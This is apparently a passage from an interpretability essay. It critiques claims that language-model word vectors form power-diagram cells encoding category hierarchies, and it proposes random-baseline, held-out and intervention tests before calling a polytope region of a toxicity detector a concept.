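Real vocabularies have more words than coordinates, so the angles are only approximately 90 degrees. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, the width of the Gemma model, where the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.02. A handful of random points there will also almost always form the corners of a polytope. Neither pattern is evidence of meaning unless it is stronger for real categories than for random ones.

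Ma and Wolfinger cite this objection and include random baselines. They trained a linear classifier to separate 40 animal words from 40 plant words, then tested it on words left out of training. For Phi-2, the error was 11% with Laguerre cells and 12% with the whitened vectors of Park and colleagues. When they mixed the two categories at random, the error rose to about 50%. This is good evidence that the trained vectors contain category information, but it hardly favours cells over whitened vectors, which did better on the same task in Gemma 2 2B, with an error of 9% against 11%.

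They also use the diagram to find hierarchies such as "animal" and "dog". Word $j$ dominates word $k$ if

$$\nu_j - \nu_k - \lVert\mathbf{c}_j - \mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2 > 0.$$

They state that the cell of $k$ then lies inside the cell of $j$, but the cells of a power diagram can't contain one another. On a line, for example, a centre at 0 with weight 5 dominates a centre at 1 with weight 0, since 5 − 0 − 1 = 4. But the point 10 belongs to the centre at 1, because $9^2 - 0 = 81$ is less than $10^2 - 5 = 95$.

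The score could still be a useful signal. To test it, they checked how often a category word dominated its members more strongly than it dominated random background words. The second number in each cell is the random baseline:

| Model | Animal | Plant | Event | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 73% / 51% | 88% / 52% | 72% / 52% | 59% / 51% |
| Pythia 70M | 92% / 54% | 90% / 54% | 56% / 54% | 45% / 54% |
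| Gemma 2 2B | 57% / 58% | 61% / 58% | 75% / 57% | 65% / 58% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 96% / 48% | 95% / 46% | 98% / 47% | 95% / 46% |

Most results are above chance, some far above, but two are below. The score also depends on more than the model's behaviour, since adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix can reverse the score's sign without changing any predictions. A useful further control would check whether "plant" dominates animal words as often as "animal" does.

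### Testing whether a region is a concept

In a toxicity detector, a concept such as "threat" would have to correspond to a group of regions, because hardly any two tokens share a single region. The group should pass three tests before it is said to mean "threat". Neither the polytope lens nor Geometric Lens has yet produced a group that passes all three for a named concept.

Reading a region or cluster as a concept first has to beat a random baseline. The researcher repeats the procedure, including the naming, on an untrained copy of the network and on random groups of texts of the same size. The people who name the groups shouldn't know which are real. Some of the comparison groups should share a word, a source or a typical length, since these can create a convincing theme even when the group doesn't represent a concept.

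The name also has to hold for new texts. To test this, the researcher fixes the group and its name, then collects comments from another source and asks raters to label them without seeing which ones fall in the group. If threats make up 2% of all the new comments but 60% of those in the group, the group is informative. The researcher also has to report how many threats fall outside the group, because a group that contains only three of every 100 threats can't explain how the detector recognises the other 97.

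Finally, an intervention has to change the output as predicted. Moving a comment's vector into the group is a weak test, because the move could change the score even if the regions didn't matter. In a ReLU detector, one can instead keep the vector fixed and force the switches into the group's typical pattern. In the toy detector, the comment (1, 2) has unit 1 off and scores 4. Forcing unit 1 on gives −1 + 2·2 = 3, which matches the on/on map $3x + y - 2$.

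If the supposed threat group does represent threats, forcing its pattern on harmless comments should raise the threat score and barely change the insult score. Forcing the same number of switches into the pattern of a randomly chosen group should affect the threat score much less. The closest equivalent in a gated model is to set a gate to zero or to a fixed positive value. This also changes the size of the signal, so the random comparison has to use gate values of the same size.
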